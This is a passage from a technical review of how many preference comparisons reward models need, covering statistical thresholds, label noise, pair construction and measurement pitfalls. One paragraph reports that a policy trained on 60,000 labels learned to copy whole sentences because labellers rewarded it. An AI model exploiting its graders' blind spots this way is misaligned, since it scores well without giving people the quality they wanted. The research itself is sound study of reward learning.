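In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained linear heads on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using labels from a gold model. In one set of experiments, they used only 512 comparisons and varied which answers went into the pairs. For safety questions, including more high-scoring answers substantially lowered accuracy, on average over ten runs. Accuracy would not have fallen this way if the heads had been at chance, so they must have learned something from 512 comparisons.

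Pukdee and colleagues also showed that the way pairs are built can change how much data a reward model needs to reach a given accuracy. They drew N answers to a prompt and paired the best with one of the others. With N = 16, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, because a larger N makes the two answers easier to tell apart. A data threshold found with N = 16 could therefore look four times as high with N = 2.

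The saving in human effort is smaller. Finding the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament takes 15 pairwise judgements, so the 2,048 pairs would need about 31,000, although an annotator who can spot the best answer at a glance would need far fewer. Pukdee and colleagues put the number of judgements at log₂ N for N answers, or four when N is 16, but four is the number of rounds in the tournament.

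| Study | Source of labels | Smallest dataset described | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | People | 8,000 | Accuracy |
| Bai and colleagues | People | Not stated | Accuracy, after earlier preference training |
| Shen and colleagues | People and AI | About 3,000 | Accuracy |
| Aouad and colleagues | Gold model | 600 | Peak gold gain |
| Pukdee and colleagues | Gold model | 512 | Accuracy |
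| Scheurer and colleagues | People | 100 | Accuracy |

### How measurement makes and hides thresholds

Some of the disagreement between these curves could come from how researchers measure and plot them. Loss can get much worse while accuracy falls only a little. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the training labels, most of their reward models kept more than 90% of their peak accuracy, but the predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5. Such models would look much closer to having learned nothing on a plot of loss than on a plot of accuracy.

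The scale of the horizontal axis also affects whether a threshold is visible. On a linear axis that runs to 300,000 comparisons, everything below 2,000 fits into the first 0.7% of the width, where a threshold would be invisible. A logarithmic axis shows that region clearly but can make steady improvement look like a threshold. For example, if accuracy starts at 50% and rises by one point for every 1,000 comparisons, it is 50.1% at 100 comparisons, 51% at 1,000 and 60% at 10,000. These points lie on a straight line on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic one they look flat and then turn sharply upwards.

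Reporting accuracy as a percentage of its final value can hide a slow start. Shen and colleagues plotted the share of a model's final accuracy that it reached with each fraction of the data, and found that only 10% to 25% of the examples in HH-RLHF were enough to pass 95%. But if the final accuracy is 70%, random guessing, which gets 50% of pairs right, reaches 71% of it. Reaching 95% means getting 66.5% of pairs right, which is 83% of the way from chance to 70%. Reporting data size as a fraction also hides the number of comparisons. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 125 million parameters averaged 60.4% accuracy after training on a tenth of the data, but this is informative about a threshold only if one knows how many comparisons that tenth contained.

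In the same experiment, accuracy fell on all three test categories, by 0.4 to 1.1 points, when the training data grew from 40% to 50% of the total, which shows how much single results can vary. Results tend to vary more at small data sizes, as Pukdee and colleagues found when they repeated their experiments with other language models. If researchers train only one model at each size, an unlucky run at 1,000 comparisons followed by a lucky one at 2,000 looks like a threshold. Averaging many runs can hide a real threshold, because if each run improves abruptly but at a different number of comparisons, the average rises smoothly.

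Small test sets make weak learning look like none. When a model's true accuracy is near 50%, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n independent pairs is about 0.5/√n. To tell 52% from 50% at two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.01, so

n = (0.5 / 0.01)² = 2,500.

With the more exact 1.96 standard errors that statisticians use for 95% confidence, the answer is about 2,400.

| Test pairs | Standard error | Accuracy two standard errors above chance |
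|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | 57.1% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 54.5% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 52.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 51.0% |

Even 2,500 test pairs are barely enough to distinguish 52% accuracy from chance. With that many pairs, the cutoff is a score of about 52%, and a model whose true accuracy is 52% would fall below it on about half of all such test sets. Detecting the difference four times out of five takes about 4,900 pairs, or more if some pairs share a prompt, because those pairs aren't independent.

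The standard errors that Scheurer and colleagues report correspond to about 500 validation pairs, so their model trained on 100 comparisons could have had a true accuracy of 50% or 57%. Researchers with a gold model can avoid this problem by using it to label more test pairs. A hospital with 1,000 comparisons from its own doctors might hold out 200. If its reward model scored 55% on those, the hospital couldn't tell whether the model had learned nothing or was good enough to improve best-of-n choices.

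## How many comparisons the statistics require

Even a training method that used its data perfectly would need some minimum number of comparisons, because the labels must contain enough information to separate good answers from bad ones. That minimum is close to zero if the useful features of every answer are already available as numbers of similar scale and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Accuracy then rises from the first few comparisons. Mathematicians and physicists have proved that other learning problems do have a threshold. A reward model could have one too if it had to learn its features as well as weight them.

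### Why features matter

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) distinguishes between using the Bradley–Terry model to rank a fixed set of competitors and using it to train a reward model. Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) used it to rank 130 language models from 1.7 million comparisons. Each model took part in about 26,000 comparisons, enough to estimate a separate score for each. Estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N comparisons. Preference datasets fall far short of that because each answer usually appears in only one comparison. A set of 2,000 comparisons contains 4,000 answers, for which N ln N is about 33,000. Separate scores would also be useless for new answers, which appear in no comparison.

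A reward model avoids this by computing the score from features, such as the entries of the hidden state *h*. Each comparison then changes the scores of all answers with similar features, so the number of comparisons needed depends mainly on the number of features, *d*, rather than the number of answers.

### The bound for a linear reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed the simplest case. They assumed that the features are known and fixed, that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. They also assumed that no feature vector is longer than L and that the vector of true weights is no longer than B. If one fits the weights to n comparisons by minimising the pairwise logistic loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

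error ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)), where γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)).

The error is the root-mean-square mistake in the predicted reward differences over the training pairs, and C is a constant. The formula omits a small term that matters only if the pairs leave some directions of feature space untested. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The factor γ reflects how much information a label gives about the size of the gap when one answer is far better than the other. It gives little, because the label is almost certain in advance. If LB rises from 1 to 5, the same guarantee requires about 870 times as many comparisons.

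When n is small, this bound is larger than the error of a model that gives every answer the same score. It therefore holds whether or not the model has learned anything, and doesn't establish a threshold near n = d. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no method can choose answers whose shortfall in reward shrinks faster than √(d/n). That result requires n to be at least a constant multiple of d, so it doesn't cover the smallest datasets.

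They also constructed a problem with four possible answers in which picking the one with the highest fitted score falls at least 0.1 short of the best possible expected reward, however large the dataset. This happens because answers that are rare in the data can have scores that are much too high by chance. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each score fixes this, and the shortfall then shrinks as 1/√n. The weakest proxies in the experiment by Gao and colleagues may have failed at best-of-1,000 for the same reason.

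### A worked example with no threshold

A toy model shows what happens when n is much smaller than d. Let *x* be the difference between the feature vectors of two answers, with d entries drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The true reward is the projection of an answer's features onto a unit vector *w*. The label y is +1 if w·x is positive and −1 if it is negative, with no noise. A simple estimate of *w* is the average of y·x over the comparisons, which is the average difference between the chosen and rejected answers' features.

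Along *w*, each comparison contributes |w·x|, which is always positive and averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. In the other d − 1 directions, the contributions are as likely to be negative as positive. They partly cancel, leaving a random vector of length about √(d/n). The overlap between the estimate and the truth, meaning the cosine of the angle between them, is therefore

overlap ≈ 0.80 / √(0.64 + d/n).

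The estimated and true directions disagree about a pair only if *x* falls in the wedge between the two dividing planes, so

accuracy = 1 − arccos(overlap)/π.

*Neural Networks* derives the same curve for a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, that learns by this kind of averaging. With d = 4,096, as in the 6.7-billion-parameter model of Stiennon and colleagues, the formulas give these values:

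| Comparisons | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 54% |
| 500 | 0.27 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 0.49 | 66% |
| 8,000 | 0.74 | 77% |

With n comparisons and d unknown weights, accuracy is about 0.5 + 0.25√(n/d) when n is small, so it rises fastest over the first comparisons. It passes 55% at about 160 comparisons, when there are 25 unknown weights per comparison.

Averaging is also crude. According to *Neural Networks*, the error rate of averaging eventually falls as 1/√n, while that of the best possible classifier falls as 0.44d/n. With ten comparisons per feature, averaging would get about 12% of pairs wrong and the best classifier about 4%.

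The proxies that Gao and colleagues trained on 2,000 comparisons did much worse than the toy model. A calibrated model with 66% accuracy has a loss of at most 0.64, while the proxies' loss averaged 0.686. Their largest proxy had less than half as many parameters as the model with 4,096 features, so it probably had fewer features to weight. Both had noiseless labels. So a shortage of labels relative to weights can't alone explain the proxies' poor performance. Either the features were less convenient than those in the toy model or the training made poor use of the data.

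Differences in feature scale can delay learning. *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a 2021 review, gives an artificial example with 100 features. The first 99 are random noise, and the last is the label divided by 100. The last feature alone would classify every example correctly, but it is much smaller than the noise. With fewer examples than features, a least-squares fit, for instance, can match the training labels using mostly the noise features, so it predicts new labels little better than chance. Once examples outnumber features, the noise can no longer match every label and the fit has to rely on the last feature, so performance jumps. Rescaling every feature to the same variance would remove the plateau. Even when the reward is linear, then, the learning curve can have a plateau if the features that matter vary much less than the others.

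### When only a few features matter

People may judge answers by a few qualities even if the hidden state has thousands of entries. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, studied linear rewards in which only k of the d weights are nonzero. The lowest achievable squared error is then proportional to k ln(d/k)/n, compared with d/n when all the weights may matter. The logarithm appears because the relevant features aren't known in advance. For k = 100 and d = 4,096, the numerator drops from 4,096 to about 370.

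Reaching that rate exactly can mean searching through every possible set of k features, which is impractical. A standard substitute, ℓ1 regularisation, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero. Yao and colleagues proved that the method's squared error is at most of order (k ln d)/n if the relevant features are not too close to combinations of the others. Without that condition, they could guarantee only the slower rate √((k ln d)/n).

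In tests on two datasets of human preferences, the penalty raised the accuracy of a linear head by at least 3 percentage points at every training size. The head was trained on 2,048 frozen features from Llama-3.2-1B. With 800 comparisons, the penalised head used only about 90 of those features, or 4%. Two heads that had learned nothing would both average 50% accuracy, so the consistent gap suggests that the penalised heads had learned something from 800 comparisons.

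At 3,200 comparisons the head used about 7% of its features. The researchers weakened the penalty as the dataset grew, which lets more features in, so 7% may not be the true share.

When they trained the whole network and penalised only the last layer, the gain shrank to 0.9 points for both Llama-3.2-1B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. That figure may be slightly too high, since it comes from the peak of a curve fitted to accuracy at different penalty strengths. A smaller gain makes sense, because a network that can change its features can also concentrate the useful information in a few of them, with or without a penalty on the final weights.

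### When the reward is not a weighted sum

Sun and colleagues dropped the assumption of linearity. Their reward model is a multilayer network that takes fixed, known features as input, and they proved that its predicted preference probabilities converge to the true ones. The proof requires the following:

- The true reward is a smooth function of the features, with smoothness β (roughly, the number of derivatives that stay bounded).
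- Comparisons with a nearly certain outcome are rare. A number α measures how rare.
- The network has limited weights, most of them zero, and training gets close to the lowest possible loss.

For large enough n, the gap between predicted and true probabilities is then at most a constant times

n^(−s/(s + d)) ln² n, where s = (1 + α)β.

The exponent makes the bound nearly useless for a hidden state of realistic size. With α = 1, β = 2 and d = 4,096, the exponent is about −0.001, so doubling the data lowers the first factor by less than 0.1%, while the ln² n factor grows by more than that. With only four features, the exponent would be −1/2. The bound is weak because it covers every smooth reward, including ones that vary differently in each region of a 4,096-dimensional space, so a particular reward may be easier to learn. The experiments in the same paper used 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons,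 so they provide little evidence about smaller datasets.

### Problems with a proven threshold

Physicists use the term "retarded learning" for cases in which a learner learns essentially nothing until it has enough data. Herschkowitz and Opper proved in *Retarded Learning* that this happens when a learner must find a special direction in unlabelled data. In one example, the data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 0.5. With fewer than four data points per dimension (16,384 points in 4,096 dimensions), even the best possible method does essentially no better than assuming that no direction is special.

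The plateau can also end abruptly. *Rigorous Bounds to Retarded Learning*, a comment on that work, describes a distribution for which the original formula puts the threshold at 16 data points per dimension. A closer analysis lowers it to about 4.5, where the overlap in the bound jumps from zero to 0.88.

Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most, has a similar threshold. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, considered data with one real direction of variation plus noise. If the signal and the noise have equal strength, the overlap between the estimated and real directions is zero until the number of samples n reaches the number of dimensions p. Above that threshold, the squared overlap is (n/p − 1)/(n/p + 1). The table compares this with the toy model, using 4,096 dimensions for both.

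| Samples | Overlap in the toy preference model | Overlap in principal component analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 8,000 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The transition is perfectly sharp only in the limit where n and p both go to infinity. Nadler found that with finite data there is no exact threshold, but the estimated direction can still suddenly stop tracking the true one.

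The third example, phase retrieval, has labels. It arises in X-ray crystallography, and each measurement gives the squared magnitude of a signal's projection onto a known vector. Mondelli and Montanari (2017), in *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval*, proved that for a signal of d complex numbers, no method beats guessing with fewer than about d measurements. Just above d, a fairly simple method does if the noise is low enough. For real numbers the threshold is d/2. They also noted that the threshold disappears if the measurements are not squared, since any fixed ratio of measurements to d is then enough to beat guessing.

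### What a single label reveals

The difference depends on whether a label is informative about the direction on average. In the toy model, the average of y·x is 0.80*w*, so each label is expected to move the estimate towards the truth. Noise makes the estimate longer and less accurate, but it can't remove this average movement towards the truth.

Squaring destroys this first-order information. A signal and its opposite produce the same squared measurements, so averaging the measurement vectors, weighted by their results, gives zero. The signal's direction shows up only in products of pairs of coordinates, which form a d × d matrix. A method can look for the matrix's leading eigenvector, the direction that the matrix stretches most. But noise also creates strongly stretched directions, and the threshold is the amount of data needed for the signal's direction to be stretched more than any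 of them.

Theorists extend this idea with the information exponent, the lowest order at which the labels correlate with the hidden direction. It is 1 if a simple average works, 2 if one needs products of pairs, and 3 if one needs products of three. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (2020) linked the exponent to how much data gradient descent needs when it uses each example once. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs about d examples for exponents 1 and 2, and d^(k−1) for a higher exponent k. For k = 3 and d = 4,096, that is 17 million examples. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) extended the lower bound from a simplified algorithm to ordinary gradient descent. Part of this requirement comes from the algorithm. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) reports that, with suitable settings,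 reusing examples reduces the requirement to roughly d for any polynomial.

A target can also mix easy and hard parts. Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*, sorted directions into "trivial" ones, which a learner can begin to find at any ratio of n to d, "easy" ones, which have a threshold proportional to d, and hard ones, for which no fixed ratio is enough. Learning one direction can make another easier. They give the example

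z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃,

where each z is the projection onto a different hidden direction. Once a learner knows z₁, the second term becomes a simple function of z₂, and knowing both does the same for z₃. Accuracy would improve in stages, but it would leave chance at the first stage, without a threshold.

### What would give a reward model a threshold

Preference labels preserve the sign of the reward difference, so a linear reward on well-scaled features behaves like the toy model. A threshold requires a reward that no weighted sum of the existing features can predict. Suppose the true reward is (u·φ)², where φ is an answer's feature vector and *u* is a hidden direction, and that φ and −φ are equally likely. Reversing the signs of both answers' features leaves the label unchanged but reverses the difference between the chosen and rejected features, so that difference averages to zero. Information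 about *u* first appears in products of features, as in phase retrieval.

A more natural case is a reward for matching the user's tone. Suppose half the prompts are formal, and the hidden state represents the prompt's formality and the answer's formality as separate features. Formal answers then win as often as they lose, so a linear head on frozen features would stay at chance no matter how many comparisons it was trained on. A network that can change its features could learn to combine the two, but might need a critical amount of data to do so. If pretraining has already produced a feature for whether the tones match, a linear head could learn the reward.

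*Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* analyses networks that have to learn their features. A network with K hidden units learns from examples labelled by another network of the same design. At first, all its units do much the same thing. They specialise only after a critical number of examples, which is proportional to K times the number of inputs when K is large. With three or more units, generalisation then jumps from poor to good, though it may already be better than chance before the jump.

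A reward model would stay at chance only if every useful quality of an answer were absent from its features, or present only in combinations or at a very small scale. One simple correlate of quality, such as length, would raise accuracy from the start. The linear heads that Pukdee and colleagues trained on 512 comparisons were above chance, so at least part of the reward in their experiments had a simple correlate in the features.

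The threshold that Gao and colleagues reported also differs from the proven ones in that it did not change with the size of the proxy. The proven thresholds are proportional to the number of dimensions, and larger language models usually have longer hidden states. A statistical explanation would therefore need a number of dimensions that is the same for every proxy, perhaps because the task determines it. Nobody has measured such a number for the prompts Gao and colleagues used.

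Preference data can have a provable threshold for another reason, if each new judge brings new unknowns. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, assumed that each person has an ideal item *u* and prefers whichever item is closer to it. Everyone shares the same measure of distance, described by an unknown matrix M. For items x and x′, the difference between the squared distances to *u* is

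xᵀMx − x′ᵀMx′ + (x − x′)·v, where v = −2Mu.

Replacing M with any other valid matrix changes the first two terms. But if a person has made at most d comparisons, and the items have no special structure, a different *v* exactly cancels the change in every comparison. Every valid matrix therefore fits the data perfectly, even if people report how strongly they prefer one item. Recruiting more people doesn't help, because each has their own *v*. The problem disappears if the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few dimensions. An ordinary reward model avoids it by fitting one set of weights to everyone's labels, but a hospital could run into it if it wanted to learn each doctor's personal standard along with a shared measure of similarity.

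## Label noise and pairs that are hard to tell apart

Label noise can't have caused the threshold that Gao and colleagues reported, because their gold labels contained no errors. Human labels do contain errors, and many are for pairs of answers of nearly equal quality. Both problems raise the number of comparisons a reward model needs, and the toy model from the previous section estimates by how much.

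### The cost of random errors

In the toy model, each correct label moves the estimated direction towards the true one by 0.80 on average. Suppose each label is wrong with probability f, regardless of the pair. A wrong label moves the estimate just as far the other way, so the average movement shrinks to

(1 − f) × 0.80 − f × 0.80 = (1 − 2f) × 0.80.

Wrong labels leave the random part of the estimate at about √(d/n), so the overlap between the estimated and true directions becomes

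overlap ≈ 0.80(1 − 2f) / √(0.64(1 − 2f)² + d/n) = 0.80 / √(0.64 + d/(n(1 − 2f)²)).

This is the formula for error-free labels with n replaced by n(1 − 2f)². Reaching the same accuracy therefore takes 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many comparisons, which is four times as many when 25% of labels are wrong and about nine times at 33.6%, the error rate in the noisy-label runs by Aouad and colleagues.

Random label errors increase the number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy, but they don't add a flat section at the start of the learning curve. With 33.6% errors, 2,000 comparisons are about as informative as 215 error-free ones, and the toy model's accuracy falls from 66% to 56%. If a task has a true threshold, errors should raise it by the same factor, because they shrink every average a method can compute from the labels.

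Errors in the test labels also hide weak learning. A model that orders 56% of pairs correctly will agree with only 53% of the labels if a quarter of them are wrong. This halves its lead over chance, so detecting that lead takes four times as many test pairs.

### Why errors on close pairs cost less

People make most of their mistakes on answers of similar quality. Sun and colleagues model a judge who chooses the better answer with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true difference in quality and β is the judge's skill. Accuracy depends only on the product βΔ, so more varied answers help as much as better judges. If β times the standard deviation of the quality difference is 1, about 67% of labels are correct. Doubling either β or the standard deviation raises this to 78%.

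In the toy model, a pair whose answers differ in quality by g moves the estimate by g, so a wrong label on a close pair moves it only slightly in the wrong direction. The average movement is the average of (1 − 2f)g, where f is now largest when g is small. The last column below shows this average, calculated numerically.

| Wrong labels | Comparisons needed, random errors | Comparisons needed, errors mostly on close pairs |
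|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 25% | 4.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 33.6% | 9.3 times | 4.2 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 11 times |

Aouad and colleagues drew their noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which produces most of its errors on close pairs, so a factor of about four is a better estimate for their runs than nine. They suggest that noisy labels require more comparisons before the expected curve appears, but they give no multiplier.

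*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on comparisons of short video clips, using either human labels or error-free labels computed from each task's true reward. On the robotics tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and fully as efficient as error-free ones. On most of the Atari games, human labels did similarly or slightly worse, often about as well as 40% fewer error-free labels. Training with human labels therefore took one to two times as many labels, because of people's mistakes and other differences such as their uneven pace of labelling.

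A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), put the rate of human mistakes at 5% to 10%. If those mistakes were random, they would raise the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. Simulated errors at these rates made little difference in most games but did considerable harm in one, Montezuma's Revenge.

### How often judges agree

Nobody knows the true error rate of human labels on written answers, but researchers can measure how often two judges agree. If both make random errors at rate f, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

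A = (1 − f)² + f², which rearranges to 2A − 1 = (1 − 2f)².

The multiplier is therefore 1/(2A − 1). Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed on 72% of pairs, which implies an error rate of 17% and a multiplier of 2.3. If their errors fell mostly on close pairs, the multiplier is about 1.6.

Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on 1,000 similarly noisy comparisons, and it scored well above chance. This is evidence against a minimum that applies to every task. If all reward models needed 2,000 error-free comparisons before they learned anything, they would need between about 3,200 and 4,500 from labellers like these.

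Agreement between labellers can be much lower. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers choose the best of four answers, so two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with their hired labellers on only 38% of sentiment questions and 46% of questions about summaries of Reddit posts.

Agreement also can't reveal mistakes that judges share. Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and easy to check, and the policy trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers concluded that the labels did not reflect the kind of quality they had wanted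 the model to learn. More comparisons from the same people would only have trained the reward model to match those people's habits more closely.

### Simulated judges with different error rates

Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments with simulated judges, using six language models, two datasets and five random seeds. Gold reward models supplied the true quality of each answer. The tested reward models were small networks or sets of decision trees that took frozen features as input. The researchers measured how much each one raised the gold score when it chose among 500 answers.

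One set of runs tested the effect of noise with 40,000 comparisons and six levels of judge skill, which produced error rates from 5% to 38%. With fewer than 10% wrong labels, the standard Bradley–Terry reward models did best. As errors increased, their performance fell more than that of an alternative that predicts from a single answer whether it won its comparison. In another set of runs, with judge skill fixed and the number of comparisons varied from 5,000 to 40,000, the alternative did better at every number of comparisons tested.

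Even with 38% errors, 40,000 comparisons would be worth about 5,400 error-free ones in the toy model, because the simulated judges made most of their errors on close pairs. The noisiest runs therefore also stay above the region where Gao and colleagues found a threshold. The best training loss depends on label quality, so a team with noisy labels should try more than one loss.

### Close pairs teach little even without errors

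Even a correct label on a close pair contributes little. In the toy model, such a pair moves the estimate only slightly towards the truth but adds as much random movement in other directions as any other pair. The number of comparisons needed is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the average quality gap.

Sun and colleagues tested extreme cases by generating ten answers to each prompt and ranking them with the gold model. In some runs they compared the two middle answers, and in others the best and the worst. If quality follows a normal distribution, the middle two differ by 0.25 standard deviations on average, two random answers by 1.13, and the best and worst by 3.08. By the square rule, a reward model would need about 21 middle pairs to learn as much as it does from one random pair. 40,000 middle pairs would therefore be equivalent to about 1,900 random pairs, and fewer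 once label errors are included.

In the experiment, reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to raise gold scores. A reward model can therefore learn almost nothing useful from tens of thousands of comparisons if the answers in each pair are too similar. A team that samples both answers from one well-trained model may have a milder form of this problem.

One remedy is to compare answers to different prompts, because these answers tend to differ more in quality. Sun and colleagues proved that this increases the average quality gap when quality is normally distributed, and in their experiments it helped most when answers to the same prompt were alike. However, they used gold models as judges. Those models can score any answer separately, but a doctor might find it hard to say whether a good summary of one case is better than a good summary of another.

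Another remedy is to generate many answers and pair the best with one of the others. Pukdee and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt and replaced 8,192 ordinary comparisons with 2,048 of these. Their labels had no errors, so none of the reduction came from more reliable judgements. In the toy model, the average gap between the paired answers grows from 1.13 to 1.88 standard deviations, which would reduce the number of comparisons needed by a factor of 2.8, compared with the measured factor of four.

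The smaller dataset required about 33,000 generated answers instead of 16,000. This is worthwhile when experts' time costs more than computing and the expert can find the best answer quickly. With few comparisons, pairing the best answer with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one, but the difference disappeared in larger datasets.

### Using the strength of a preference

An ordinary label records which answer won but not by how much. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) adds this information by sorting small groups of comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and training the reward model to give larger score differences to the stronger preferences. If a group contains only one comparison, the loss reduces to the usual pairwise logistic loss, so a team can mix comparisons with and without strength information.

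One study measured preference strength by agreement among annotators, using a dataset with four annotations per pair. This approach raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3 percentage points. It also matched the standard method's score with about 30% fewer pairs.

This method needs fewer pairs, but each pair needs four judgements, so a team that would otherwise collect one label per pair would have to pay for 2.8 times as many judgements. Cheaper measures of preference strength did not work as well. Response times were uninformative in this dataset, and asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear improved the score by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance.

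In the toy model, if a quarter of labels are wrong at random, a majority vote of three labels per pair reduces the error rate to 16%. But three different pairs with one label each are still worth about 1.6 times as much as one pair with three labels. When new answers are cheap to generate, a team using the ordinary loss should usually label a new pair next.

A different approach is to discard the closest pairs. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on all their data and used it to score both answers in each pair. They then trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest score differences. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest score differences, but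 less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest, so the labels in that last group may have contained almost no usable information.

The selected data produced better policies. With Llama-2-7B, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen answers rose from 80% to 90% when the researchers kept 60% of the pairs. The share rose from 64% to 75% for Mistral-7B with half the pairs, and from 65% to 70% for a 3-billion-parameter model with 40% of them. These are the best results from several cut-offs, so they look somewhat better than results from a cut-off chosen in advance would.

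The reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs barely changed. Lin and colleagues also report a higher "calibrated accuracy", but this is a model's average confidence in the labelled answer, so it can rise without the model getting more pairs right. When they kept the closest pairs instead, accuracy fell below 50%.

This method saves little money for a team with a small budget, because the team must pay for all the labels before discarding some. A first reward model trained on a few hundred comparisons would also estimate the differences poorly. A more promising version would use an existing reward model to remove close pairs before experts see them, although that model might also remove pairs that only experts can tell apart.

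### What large gaps leave untaught

A reward model trained on easy comparisons can learn to reject bad answers without learning to choose between good ones. If a hospital always pairs its best discharge summary with its worst, the model may learn to recognise complete, readable summaries. But those pairs would give it little training in ranking a clumsy summary with the right dose above a fluent one with the wrong dose.

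The method of pairing determines which distinctions are missing from the data. When two answers are chosen at random, both are below the median in a quarter of pairs. When the best of 16 answers is paired with a random one of the others, this happens about once in 65,000 pairs, because all 16 answers would have to be below the median. However, both answers are in the top tenth in about 5% of these pairs, compared with 1% of random pairs. Pairing the best answer with a random alternative therefore keeps some comparisons between very good answers, while always pairing it with the worst of the 16 removes almost all of them.

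Pukdee and colleagues also derived how far apart the learned scores should be. If no two answers tie and the rejected answer is an independent random draw, the score difference between answers at quality percentiles F and F′ is

(N − 1) ln(F/F′).

With N = 16, this gap is 8.8 between the 90th percentile and the median, but only 1.4 between the 99th and the 90th. A larger N widens both gaps, but fine distinctions at the top remain much harder to learn than coarse ones.

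In the artificial data, the harm from missing comparisons outweighed the benefit of wide gaps as the dataset grew. A large N worked better on small datasets, but from 8,192 comparisons onwards N = 2 did at least as well, and at 131,072 it was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8. This reversal did not appear with real prompts, perhaps because the test pairs did not cover all levels of quality evenly.

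The best mix of answers also depended on the task. On safety questions, adding high-scoring answers had lowered accuracy, but adding low-scoring ones raised it. On school mathematics problems, adding the highest-scoring answers also did harm, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to a shortage of answers between the plausible but wrong solutions and the correct ones. Lin and colleagues likewise found that keeping less than about half of their data made policies worse, and they suspected that the reward model was learning an oversimplified preference.

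For a small specialised dataset, it is reasonable to start with pairs of clearly different answers, then spend part of the budget on pairs that cover the mistakes that matter most in that field. The answers in each of these later pairs should differ in one important respect, such as the dose, that experts can judge reliably.

### Simple and difficult tasks

Some tasks need few comparisons because the reward depends on a few simple quantities. In the robotics experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the rewards were linear or quadratic functions of quantities such as position and speed. Their reward networks had two layers of 64 units and did not use a pretrained language model. With 700 human labels, the robots performed nearly as well on all eight tasks as robots trained by reinforcement learning with the true reward. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900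 labels, in less than an hour.

Each label compared two 1.5-second clips of 15 to 60 time steps each, so it gave information about many states. Comparing single frames would have required many more labels. The researchers also collected new comparisons as the robot's behaviour changed, which kept the data relevant. These advantages make 700 comparisons a poor guide to how many a language model needs, but the result shows that neural reward models don't always need 2,000.

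Atari games were harder. The reward network had to learn from images, and the researchers used 5,500 human labels per game. Agents learned a good deal in most of the seven games but never beat the first level of Q*bert with human labels, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

| Study | Task | Human labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robotics | 700 | Close to training on the true reward |
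| Christiano and colleagues | Atari games | 5,500 | Substantial learning in most games |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Positive or descriptive style | 5,000 | About as good as 20,000 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summarisation | 15,000 to 60,000 | Mixed gains from more labels |

Ziegler and colleagues found a similar contrast in language tasks. For continuing a story in a positive or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000, and results got worse only with fewer than that. One policy trained on 2,500 labels performed poorly, but the researchers attributed this to randomness in reinforcement learning. Each label marked the best of four answers, so it gave more information than an ordinary comparison.

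The summarisation experiment used between 15,000 and 60,000 labels. People preferred the 60,000-label policy to the 15,000-label one for 79% of Reddit posts, but for only 47% of news articles. On Reddit posts, they preferred the 60,000-label policy to the 30,000-label one only 40% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how many labels summarisation needs.

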